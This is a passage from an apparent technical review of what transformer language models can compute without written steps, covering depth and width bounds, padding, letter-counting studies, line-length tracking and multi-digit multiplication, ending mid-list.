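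A model's failure can look like a limit on depth when it has another cause. He and colleagues gave full-size open Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the five-object problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. Without written steps, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. This is close to guessing, as the theory predicts for long lists on this problem. But the models did equally badly on two versions of the task that lie in TC⁰, one of which amounts to adding numbers that wrap around at 60. A limit on depth cannot explain the failures on those two versions, and four rotations are too few for it to matter in any version.

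### Bounds that depend on the size of the model

Some theorems take the model's width into account and so come closer to actual networks. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that names the mothers of n people and then the professions of n people, and asks for the profession of John's mother. They study a single attention layer with H heads, the units that each carry out attention separately. Each head outputs d numbers of p bits. They prove that the layer must answer some questions wrongly if

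H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

The left side is the number of bits that the position of the question can receive from the sentences about professions. The layer looks up the mother's name at the same time, so it cannot yet select her profession. The bits would therefore have to describe the whole table of professions, which takes n log₂ n bits. Adding a layer solves this, because one layer can find the mother and the next can look up her profession.

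For a large model, the bound also matters only when the prompt is very long. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads with 128 numbers each, or about 200,000 bits at 16 bits per number, so the inequality holds only if the prompt lists more than about 14,000 people. The theorem doesn't apply to the question about the performer of "Imagine", because the facts it draws on are stored in the weights and the model has dozens of layers to retrieve them.

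Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the approach to any fixed number of layers. They prove that L layers cannot compose L functions over a prompt of n tokens if

Hdp ≤ n<sup>1/2<sup>4L</sup></sup>.

A small model with L + 1 layers can do it, and so can a one-layer model that writes L steps. This was the first proof of an advantage for written steps that needs no unproven assumption such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. It has very little practical relevance, though, because for two layers and a million-token prompt the right side is about 1.06, and every real model is far above that.

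A transformer's ability to count depends largely on how its width compares with the number of different items. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies the task of counting how often the last token of a sequence has occurred in it. If the width is at least the vocabulary size, each token can have its own direction, and averaging the vectors gives a complete table of frequencies. If the vocabulary is larger than the width, the directions overlap and the counts interfere.

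A different method has the last token attend only to copies of itself. If there are c copies, each receives a weight of 1/c, and the MLP has to turn 1/c back into c. This works with a large vocabulary too, but the MLP must get wider as the sequence gets longer.

For networks of any depth, Yehudai and colleagues use sequences in which one token occurs N times and is followed by one more token. They prove that on some such sequence the error is at least

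N/2 − KR / (m<sup>1/d</sup> − 1),

where K limits how strongly the output can react to a change in the input and R is the length of the longest token vector. With a width of 4,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the denominator is about 0.003. The subtracted term is then about 350 times KR, so the bound excludes only networks that react very weakly to their input, unless N is enormous. Solutions exist with larger weights, but Yehudai and colleagues argue that they are numerically unstable and practically impossible to learn. That is a claim about training, not about what a transformer can represent.

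Their experiments support it for small models. Transformers with widths of 16 to 64, trained from scratch, made larger errors as the vocabulary grew past the width, and adding layers and heads only delayed the drop in accuracy. They also asked four language models with two to four billion parameters to count directly. All four got worse on longer sequences, but Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training included much more code, mathematics or synthetic logic, did far better than Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The four have broadly similar designs, so training probably accounts for much of the difference.

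The bound is more relevant to counting how often a particular word occurs in a long document. It does not explain a wrong letter count for "strawberry", because there are only 26 letters and a model with thousands of dimensions has ample room for a separate direction for each.

### Padding adds parallel work

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that fixed-depth transformers with enough blank filler tokens, which theorists call padding, can solve every problem in TC⁰ and nothing outside it. The number of filler tokens may grow as any polynomial in n, and the proof uses the same kind of idealised attention as their earlier work.

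A transformer can use padding to test many possibilities at once. For example, it could check whether any three numbers in a list of 100 add up to zero by assigning each ordered triple to its own blank token. This takes a million tokens, but the transformer can compute all the sums in the same few layers, and the final position only has to check whether any sum is zero. The general proof similarly uses n<sup>k</sup> tokens to cover every combination of values for k variables in a logical formula.

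A padded transformer with a fixed number of layers still cannot compose permutations of five objects, however much padding it has, assuming again that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Looping the layers about log n times gives it enough depth to combine the permutations in pairs. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) confirms that depth and numerical precision are the main factors in what padded transformers can solve, and that with constant precision they cannot solve problems outside the AC classes.

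Claude Opus 4.5's improvement with filler is compatible with this theory if the extra positions did parallel work. But the theory doesn't predict the improvement, because training may not find a solution that padding makes possible.

### Long tasks in practice

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how many simple steps language models can carry out in a row in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. It then lists some of the words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and the plan, so only the execution can go wrong. For each model, they searched for the greatest list length at which at least 80% of the model's totals were correct.

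Without written steps, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, reached that level with even two words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, reached it with up to about 200 words, Claude Sonnet 4 with up to 432, and GPT-5 with more than 1,000. These figures date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five.

The theorems on written steps do not predict the failure at two words, though Sinha and colleagues describe it as consistent with them. Adding a list of numbers of any length is in TC⁰, and with two words the task is only two lookups and an addition. Sinha and colleagues note that their results are observations about trained models, not inherent properties of transformers, and that further training on the task might change them.

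The experiment also measures how often a written step goes wrong, which the theorems do not cover. If each step is correct with probability p and the model never repairs a mistake, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p<sup>H</sup>. An 80% success rate over 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about 1 in 4,500 per step, compared with about 1 in 900 for 200 steps. Reasoning models can notice and correct mistakes, so their actual error rates may be higher than these.

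Earlier errors can also lead to new ones. In another version of the test, the model received one word at a time and wrote the new total after each. Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, always got the first total right, but by the fifteenth word fewer than half of its runs were still error-free. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the history, models without thinking, including the largest tested, made more new mistakes. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not.

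Direct answers have improved since then, judging by Greenblatt's arithmetic results for Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests can't be compared closely, because Greenblatt's needs no dictionary and has no 80% threshold. If Opus 4.5, like recent open models, has gained few layers, most of the improvement probably comes from what the model has learned to do with its layers.

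## Counting letters in a word

A network with a fixed number of layers can count the r's in "strawberry", so a model's wrong answer must have a more specific cause than limited depth. The model may not encode the spelling of its tokens, may not tally the right letter, or may compute the total but fail to carry it through to the output. Researchers have looked for the failure at each of these steps and still disagree about where it occurs.

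### How models learn spellings they never see

Tokenizers typically split "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025). The network receives these as three vocabulary numbers. The number for "berry" doesn't encode the token's spelling, so the model has to learn from text that it contains two r's, just as it learns that berries are edible.

*The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty of learning spelling from ordinary text in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A word fully determines its spelling, but the sentences around "strawberry" reveal almost nothing about its letters, because writers have no reason to mention what every reader can see. A model that learns by predicting words from their context therefore gets little information about spelling.

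Language models eventually get enough signal from training to learn which letters their tokens contain. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) varied the training text and the tokenizer and traced this knowledge to two sources: the tokenizer's rules for merging letters into tokens, which leave statistical traces in the text, and the association between the form of words and their meaning. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) found that large models spell out tokens letter by letter with high accuracy, although a token's initial vector doesn't fully encode its letters. Later layers must supply the rest, which leaves fewer layers for counting.

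To study when this knowledge appears, Cosma and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language. Its words were random strings of four, six or eight letters, and each word was a single token. Seven of the 19 tasks manipulated whole words, such as by reversing word order, and the other 12 manipulated letters, such as by removing every r. None of the tasks involved counting, so the experiment tests access to letters separately from the ability to count them.

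The models learned the word tasks fairly easily. On the letter tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for much of the training and then rose abruptly. The table shows how many training steps passed before the letter tasks emerged, which Cosma and colleagues define as accuracy passing 0.5%, for words of four letters:

| Vocabulary | 10 million parameters | 45 million | 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 words | Not within 750,000 steps | 180,000 | 81,000 |
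| 16,384 words | Not within 750,000 steps | 260,000 | 110,000 |

Doubling the vocabulary delayed the emergence of the general ability by a factor of about 1.4, close to the square root of 2. Cosma and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which describes how separate links suddenly join into one connected network. On this view, the model learns links between tokens and letters one by one, and the ability appears once enough of them connect, with the number of links needed growing with the square root of the vocabulary size.

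When a small added module gave the model the letters of each token, every combination in the table learned the letter tasks earlier, after 20,000 to 110,000 steps. Without the module, 10-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia sentences with the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers never learned them. Commercial models are thousands of times larger, and larger models learned sooner in these experiments. The results explain why spelling comes late in training, but not why a model that can already spell "strawberry" would miscount its r's.

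### "Strawberry" answered directly and in writing

Suppose a model knows the spelling of its tokens and receives the prompt "The number of r's in strawberry is". In the early layers, it can look up how many r's each token contains: none in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry". Attention can bring the first two counts to the position of "berry", where an MLP can add all three counts to get three. Attention in a higher layer then has to carry this total to the final position, and the remaining layers have to turn it into the token "3".

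The order of the prompt also matters. Here the letter comes before the word, so the model can single out r's while it processes "strawberry". If the prompt were "In strawberry, the number of r's is", information about which letter to count would not be available at the word's positions, so the model would have to store a count for every letter or do the counting at a later position.

Writing the letters out lets later passes read them, but that isn't always enough. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* describes an ordinary model that correctly wrote S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, said it saw one R, and then concluded that there were two. The model still counted all ten letters at once. The running tally shown earlier avoids this by adding one r at a time.

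### Which explanations survived testing

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models to count a given letter in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the eight open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. The prompt didn't forbid written reasoning, so some of these answers may have included it. When Xu and Ma asked for reasoning, GPT-4o scored close to 100%.

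They then tested three popular explanations for the errors. For tokenization, they forced the tokenizer to split the queried word into one token per letter. Accuracy didn't noticeably improve, and some models got worse. Xu and Ma therefore reject tokenization as the cause, but the result shows only that giving a model the letters is not enough to make it count them. Tokenization could still be a cause, because a direct count requires both access to the letters and a way to add them up, and providing the first doesn't help a model that lacks the second. Words also rarely appear in this form in training data.

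Xu and Ma's tests also gave little support to the view that models have seen too little text at the level of letters, but the evidence was indirect. They spelled out film reviews and tweets letter by letter and asked models to classify the sentiment, for example as positive or negative. Accuracy dropped only slightly. However, this task requires a model to assemble letters into words, and a model that does this well could still be poor at taking a token apart to count its letters.

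The remaining explanation, from Yehudai and colleagues' theory of counting, suggests that more distinct letters should make the task harder. Xu and Ma varied the number of distinct letters while holding word length fixed, and found no clear effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3. This is the clearest of the three results, and it fits the earlier point that large models are wide enough for 26 letters. Accuracy did fall once words had more than about ten letters.

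Researchers disagree about how much tokenization contributes to letter-counting errors. *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark for counting and locating letters, reports that other properties correlate more strongly with accuracy. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *StochasTok*, call tokenization a key factor. Hou, Hu and Zhang, in *SubTokenTest*, also trace the errors to tokenization, and add that reading text-based maps and tables depends on the same skill. These positions are compatible if tokenization makes letters hard for a model to identify and counting them is a separate difficulty.

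When Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on letter-counting examples, its accuracy on new examples rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting how many different letters a word contains fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. The training examples included written reasoning before the answer, so the improvement is not evidence that the model got better at counting without it.

Commercial models have since learned the famous "strawberry" example. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots from November 2025 in which the most advanced models answered the original question correctly, but ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 got variants of it wrong. Gemini also answered incorrectly when the question included an extra r in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. Further screenshots from January 2026 suggest that developers had trained their models on the question itself. A few selected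 screenshots can't show how often such errors occur, but "strawberry" is clearly no longer a good test word.

### A readable count and a wrong answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked inside models that get letter counts wrong. They tested twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, half base models and half trained further to follow instructions. They gave each model 10,000 prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is" and took the most likely next token as its answer, so every answer came from a single forward pass. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%.

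The base models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma models almost always said 1, and Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers. Most of the instruction-trained models alternated between 1 and 2, and accuracy was still only around 40%.

Always answering 1 is a reasonable default in ordinary text, where most letters that occur in a word occur only once. This default, rather than difficulty in counting, may explain why Datta and colleagues found that models did worse on vowels and on words with more tokens. Vowels are more likely to repeat, as are letters in long words, and a model that always answers 1 is wrong whenever the letter repeats.

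Datta and colleagues next trained linear probes to read the count from the models' activations, one probe for each letter at each layer. They tested the probes only on words that had not appeared in the probes' training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, the results depended on the position:

- Within single tokens, the probes read a letter's count with more than 90% accuracy in the early layers.
- At the last token of the word, they read the count for the whole word with more than 80% accuracy, so the activations there combined information from several tokens.
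- At the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%.

Across all the models, the probes' accuracy at the last token of the word was above 80% in most layers. The probes could recover the correct count even when the model's answer was wrong.

To find out what happened to the count, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to wrong answers and tracked the gap

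probability of the model's answer − probability of the correct answer.

The gap widened mostly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, it grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP, 9 in the final layer's attention heads, and 8 in the final MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the increase, about 7.5 points, came from the final MLP. The effect varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

They also used activation patching, with pairs of prompts that ask for different counts, such as the a's in "apple" and the a's in "ada". They ran the second prompt with one activation copied from the first, then measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the first prompt's answer:

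restoration = (Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>second</sub>) / (Δ<sub>first</sub> − Δ<sub>second</sub>).

Here Δ is the score of the first prompt's correct answer minus the average score of its two highest-scoring alternatives. A restoration of 1 means the copied activation fully restored the preference for the correct answer, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it made that answer less likely. No attention head had a strong, consistent effect. Most effects were below 5% and scattered over many layers. One head in the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a negative effect of 10% to 15%.

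Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the correct count and that a few late components suppress it. The repeated-token study described earlier found a similar pattern.

### Does the model use the count?

Even if a probe appears to read a letter count, the model may not be suppressing one. The probe may be finding information that the model never uses, or it may not be reading a count at all. Datta and colleagues left out the usual control tasks, arguing that a probe can't have memorised the answers for words it has never seen. That is right, but the probe could still learn general clues that carry over to new words. It could do well by reading a word's length or ending, since long words tend to contain more e's than short ones and a word that ends in "-ness" has at least two s's.

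*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem in 16 models. Two of its counting tasks use examples chosen so that such clues in the word carry no information about the answer. It also compares prompts that ask about a word with prompts that only mention it. The study distinguishes information that the model stores with the word, whatever the prompt asks, from a signal that appears in late layers in response to the question. Datta and colleagues' probes at the word may have read mostly the stored information, which is not necessarily a step towards any answer.

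The widening gap between the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers is also weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. Whenever the model answers wrongly, the gap is positive at the output because the model gives its own answer the highest probability. In early layers, the logit lens may assign almost no probability to any of the numbers, so the gap starts near zero and has to grow in later layers. To show that late layers override the correct answer, one would need to show that it was more probable than the wrong answer before those layers.

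The patching experiment has a similar limitation. It used only pairs in which the model favored the correct answer for the first prompt. If a model nearly always answers 1, then 1 was probably the correct answer to most of those prompts, so the experiment largely examined cases where the default was right. A general preference for low numbers could produce this default without any circuit for counting. A fact about the word might then be readable from the model even though the model doesn't use it to produce the answer.

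The range of model sizes is also small. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern in models about four times larger and suggest that scale doesn't solve the problem, but they acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently. According to *Character Information in Language Models*, the late signal that responds to the question grows with scale. Larger models may therefore develop a connection that small ones lack.

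### A count that models do use

Language models can keep track of characters in a single pass when a task in their training data requires it. Much of the text they learn from, such as source code and old emails, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to estimate how many characters the line contains and whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

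In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, but only eight are left, so the model predicts a line break. Several attention heads in the first layer produce a rough character count. Each estimates how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiplies this by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate. Other heads compare it with the width of earlier lines, and later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

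Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses this count. The count lies in a six-dimensional subspace of the activations, along a curve on which neighbouring points represent neighbouring counts. Removing this subspace did little harm except where the next token was a line break. Replacing the representation of 42 characters with that of another count changed whether the model broke the line. The study of letter counts lacks this kind of causal evidence.

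Some open models can also predict line breaks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested them on text with lines of up to 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B, one of the models that Datta and colleagues found unable to count letters, correctly predicted 77.9% of the breaks. Pythia-410m scored 63.8% and the much larger GPT-2 XL only 19.7%, so size alone didn't determine success. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to training data. It used probes to read the position in the line from the models' activations, but didn't test whether the models used that information.

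Tracking line length is easier than counting letters in some ways. The model needs each token's length but not its spelling, and a rough total is often good enough, whereas a letter count that is off by one is wrong. Probes of Claude 3.5 Haiku's early layers had a typical error of about five characters. Text with fixed line widths also gives the model feedback at the end of every line, while few texts state how many r's a word contains.

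*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks. The model began to predict them accurately at about the time it formed an ordered representation of the character count. Early in training, removing the part of the activations that would later hold the count had no effect, but the model came to depend on that part as the representation formed. If letter counts rarely help to predict the next token, training may never build a similar link between a word's spelling and a numerical answer.

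### Letters that arrive one at a time

*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, September 2026) studies counting without the complication of spelling. A model sees one capital letter per turn of a conversation and has to say at the end which of two target letters appeared more often. The standard version has 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. One running total is enough to solve the task. If the targets are E and H, the total goes up by 1 for each E and down by 1 for each H, and its sign at the end gives the answer.

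The experiment covered seven recent models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The software filled in the reply "WAIT" after every letter but the last, so that each model saw the whole sequence. At the last letter, the experiment split into two branches. In one, the model answered directly, and in the other it could first generate up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Both branches had the same history, so any difference between them arose after the last letter had arrived.

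Xue and colleagues scored the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct letter, so lower scores are better. Guessing, with 50% on each letter, scores 0.69. Direct answers averaged close to 0.69, and were worse than that in all but the two conditions with the clearest majorities. An average can be worse than guessing because the measure heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Direct answers were worse on longer sequences, even though the majorities were larger in absolute terms. Written reasoning improved the score at every length and level of difficulty.

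To find out which letters influenced the answer, Xue and colleagues fitted a regression to the final scores:

y = b + w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>T</sub>x<sub>T</sub>.

Here y is how strongly the model favours E over H at the end, b is the model's general bias, and x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if letter i is an E, −1 if it is an H and 0 otherwise. The integration weight w<sub>i</sub> is how much an E or H in position i affects y. A model that counts accurately gives every position the same weight.

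In direct answers, the first letters had slightly raised weights, the middle of the sequence had very little weight, and the last letters had by far the most. A direct answer therefore tends towards H if most of the final letters are H's, even when the sequence contains 22 E's and only 18 H's. After written reasoning, all positions had nearly equal weights.

Xue and colleagues measured attention from the answer position in four of the models and found that, with or without reasoning, attention to the original letters was concentrated on the first and last ones. Reasoning therefore did not help by spreading attention evenly across the letters. In the reasoning texts they inspected, the models went through the letters again, wrote down counts and sometimes checked them, and attention from the answer position went partly to those counts. The length of the reasoning depended much more on the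 number of letters than on how close the result was.

The models did not learn to count directly through practice. Xue and colleagues had them play ten games in one conversation and, after each game, told them only whether their answer was correct. The models became more confident but assigned less probability to the correct letter, and the last letter influenced their answers even more.

Xue and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours the view that reasoning builds a count that the direct answer lacked. They don't rule out that a count already existed and reasoning made it easier to use. They selected the reasoning texts as illustrations, and attention to a written count doesn't prove that the count caused the answer. They also didn't check whether the models' activations contained a running count before the reasoning began. The tested models use at most 12 billion parameters per token,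 so it is unknown whether the largest current models have the same weakness.

### Overridden or never formed

According to Datta and colleagues, the count exists and late layers override it. According to Xue and colleagues, direct answers probably never had a complete count. The two studies set different tasks, so both could be right:

| | Datta and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
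| Input | An existing word in one or a few tokens | 20 to 60 random letters, one per turn |
| Where the count could come from | Knowledge of the word, or a count made during the pass | Only a count made during the conversation |
| Question | How often does one letter occur? | Which of two letters occurs more often? |
| Typical direct error | A default number, or an apparently random one | Too much weight on the last letters |
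| Main evidence | Probes, logit lens and patching | Weights fitted to the answers, and attention |

A model may have learned that "berry" has two r's the way it learns any other fact about a word. It can't have learned the count for a random sequence of 40 letters, so it must work that out from the conversation. Finding a readable count for a word is therefore no reason to expect one in Xue and colleagues' task.

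The pattern of errors in this case is also evidence against simple suppression, in which the models have a complete count but late layers replace it with a default answer. If that were happening, the individual letters should hardly matter, but direct answers depended on them, especially the last few. A late component that favours the most recent letter could still produce this pattern while overriding a correct count, so the weights alone can't rule out suppression.

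A more decisive experiment would give the same models the same real words and random strings in two formats, as ordinary text and one letter per turn. Researchers could train probes to read the running count at every position. They would need to choose strings whose length, recent letters and familiar endings don't predict the count. They could then edit the activations to change the encoded count, for example from two to three, and see whether the direct answer changes too. They could also switch off the late components that Datta and colleagues identified.

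If a count is readable and switching off those components makes the answers correct, late layers were overriding it. If the probes find a count for real words but not for random strings, the model probably knows the letter counts of words without being able to count letters in a new string. If the count is readable but neither intervention affects the answer, the model has the information but does not use it to answer. Xue and colleagues suggest also testing written reasoning by altering the counts that the model has written down. If the final answer follows the altered counts, the model is relying on them.

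## Multiplying numbers of several digits

Multiplication is difficult for a model because it has to combine the digits. The prompt contains every digit it needs, whereas in letter counting the hidden spelling is an obstacle. Studies of small networks trained only to multiply show in some detail how a transformer can multiply without written steps, and why training often fails to produce one that does. Large language models are harder to analyse and may work differently.

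### One column at a time

Long multiplication is easier to analyse if one adds up all the digit products that belong in the same column. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, so that in 1234 × 5678 the digit a<sub>0</sub> is 4 and b<sub>0</sub> is 8. Then, for each column k,

s<sub>k</sub> = sum of a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> over all pairs with i + j = k

t<sub>k</sub> = s<sub>k</sub> + r<sub>k</sub>

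c<sub>k</sub> = t<sub>k</sub> mod 10

r<sub>k+1</sub> = ⌊t<sub>k</sub> / 10⌋.

Here s<sub>k</sub> is the column sum, r<sub>k</sub> is the carry from the column to the right (0 for the units) and t<sub>k</sub> is their total. The answer digit c<sub>k</sub> is the last digit of the total, and the remaining digits are carried to the next column.

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
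|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3×8 + 4×7 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2×8 + 3×7 + 4×6 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1×8 + 2×7 + 3×6 + 4×5 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1×7 + 2×6 + 3×5 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1×6 + 2×5 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 7,006,652.

The middle columns contain the most products, with four in column 3 and one in each end column. The lowest digits of the answer need only a few products. The low digits of the factors affect the highest digits of the answer only through carries, so the leading digits of the factors are usually enough to estimate those. The middle digits can't be computed from a few products or estimated from the leading digits, because the network needs the exact last digit of a total that combines many products.

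The leading 7 depends on carries from columns that a model writing from left to right has not yet reached. Researchers who train networks to multiply therefore often reverse the digits so that the network writes the units first. That helps, but the answer still doesn't show the carries. After writing the 2 in the units column, the network has to work out again that the total was 32 and that 3 carries over.

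### Accuracy by number of digits

Multiplication used to be a common example of what language models cannot do. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a paper on the limits of transformers, tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on it. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports that without written steps, GPT-4 multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 4% of the time, and never did so with numbers of five or more digits. With written steps, its accuracy was 77% at four digits, 44% at five, 3% at seven and zero at nine.

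Direct answers have improved a great deal since then. In July 2026, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, reported that most models solve more than 90% of three-digit products without reasoning, whereas five-digit products are beyond even frontier models. Four digits separated the models best. Each of 13 models answered the same 1,000 problems after ten solved examples, with reasoning switched off. Nine of the results were:

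| Model | Direct accuracy, four digits |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6% |
| GLM-5 | 42.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |

The ranking is not reliable. Baherwani and colleagues began the reply with "Answer:" wherever the provider allowed it, which was not the case for the two GPT models. For those, they discarded replies that contained reasoning, which tends to remove the harder problems and inflate the score. The top figure also depends on how the model is run. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service, 90.6% on the researchers' own servers, and 0% on those servers without the ten examples. Still, the table is enough to refute the claim, repeated by the University of Chicago Data Science Institute, that even state-of-the-art systems fail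 to multiply four-digit numbers.

With written steps, the best models now go much further. In April 2026, every model tested in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) failed at 15 digits. About six months later, *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten models on products of 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each length and an output limit of 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right. Their only mistakes in the test were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Twenty problems per length are too few to rule out an occasional error, but GPT-4's limit of about seven digits no longer applies. Most of the open-weight models failed on long problems because they ran out of tokens.

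Written steps help only if each one is small enough for the network to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes very small models that learned to split multiplication problems into partial products. For 983 × 43, the model got all six partial products right but answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add as many as nine partial products in one step, with no running total, and its accuracy on whole problems was 0%.

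Mohsenvand took the opposite approach and made the steps as small as possible. The system combines Qwen3.5-0.8B with a small trained add-on. In each forward pass, the model receives three cells of a worksheet and produces a digit, a carry and the next operation. Ordinary software then writes these down and moves to the next three cells. The product 74,829 × 6,153 takes 56 passes. The three cells are the model's only input, so only 2,446 different inputs are possible, and Mohsenvand checked all of them. Multiplication is therefore exact at any length, provided the surrounding software is correct. Without the add-on, the model gets 12 of the 2,446 right.

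Ordinary written reasoning can't be checked this way, because each step can also read the earlier ones. Mohsenvand proves that a model working under this condition can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem. A model can also write correct partial products and then recall the final answer without using them. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) tests for this by replacing one partial product with a wrong number while the model is still writing.

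### Training with steps that disappear

Written steps show a network how to reach the answer during training, and they store its intermediate results when it answers. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the idea of using written steps in training but storing the intermediate results in the network's activations when it answers.

Deng and colleagues later found a simpler way to do this, now the usual form of implicit chain-of-thought training. It starts with a network that has learned to write its working. With the digits reversed, the training example for 12 × 34 is

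2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4,

where 8 4 stands for 48 (12 × 4) and 0 6 3 for 360 (12 × 30). Training then removes the working from the left, first the 8, then the 4, and so on, until the network has to go straight from the question to 8 0 4. At each stage it has only a little more to do internally than before. Each removal makes the network's error jump, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and occasionally removed extra tokens ahead of schedule.

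They applied this to GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters:

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps kept and written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With specialised training, a model that is tiny by current standards can multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps. For 11-digit numbers, it needed to write out only some of the steps.

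### Inside a two-layer network that multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, reverse-engineered the simplest network they could find that learns multiplication through implicit chain-of-thought training but not through ordinary training. It has two layers with four attention heads each, and multiplies four-digit numbers written with the units digit first. After implicit chain-of-thought training, it solved all 1,000 new problems. The same network trained only on questions and answers solved under 1%, as did a larger one with 12 layers and eight heads.

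The failed network still got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the four in between. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in one-layer networks that multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit, which also learned the outermost digits first.

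Some networks trained on answers alone do better than this. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small reached 29% at four digits, after general pretraining and with ten times as many multiplication problems. They also list a two-billion-parameter arithmetic model, MathGLM-2B, at 95%. These models differ from Bai and colleagues' in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show that size helped, but it does show that the failure at 12 layers isn't a general rule about scaling.

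Bai and colleagues tested which input digits each answer digit depended on by changing one input digit at a time and measuring the effect on the answer digits' scores. In the successful network, the answer digits depended on the input digits they should, but in the failed one, the middle answer digits depended less than they should on the early, low-order digits of the factors. A probe could also read the column total t<sub>k</sub> far more accurately from the successful network.

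The successful network multiplies by storing pairs of digits at some positions and fetching them later. To compute the hundreds digit of 1234 × 5678, which it receives as 4 3 2 1 × 8 7 6 5, the network needs the products 2×8, 3×7 and 4×6, and the carry from the lower columns.

1. In the first layer, attention at the position of the 8 picks up the pair 2 and 8.
2. At the position of the 6, one head picks up 3 and 7 and another picks up 4 and 6.
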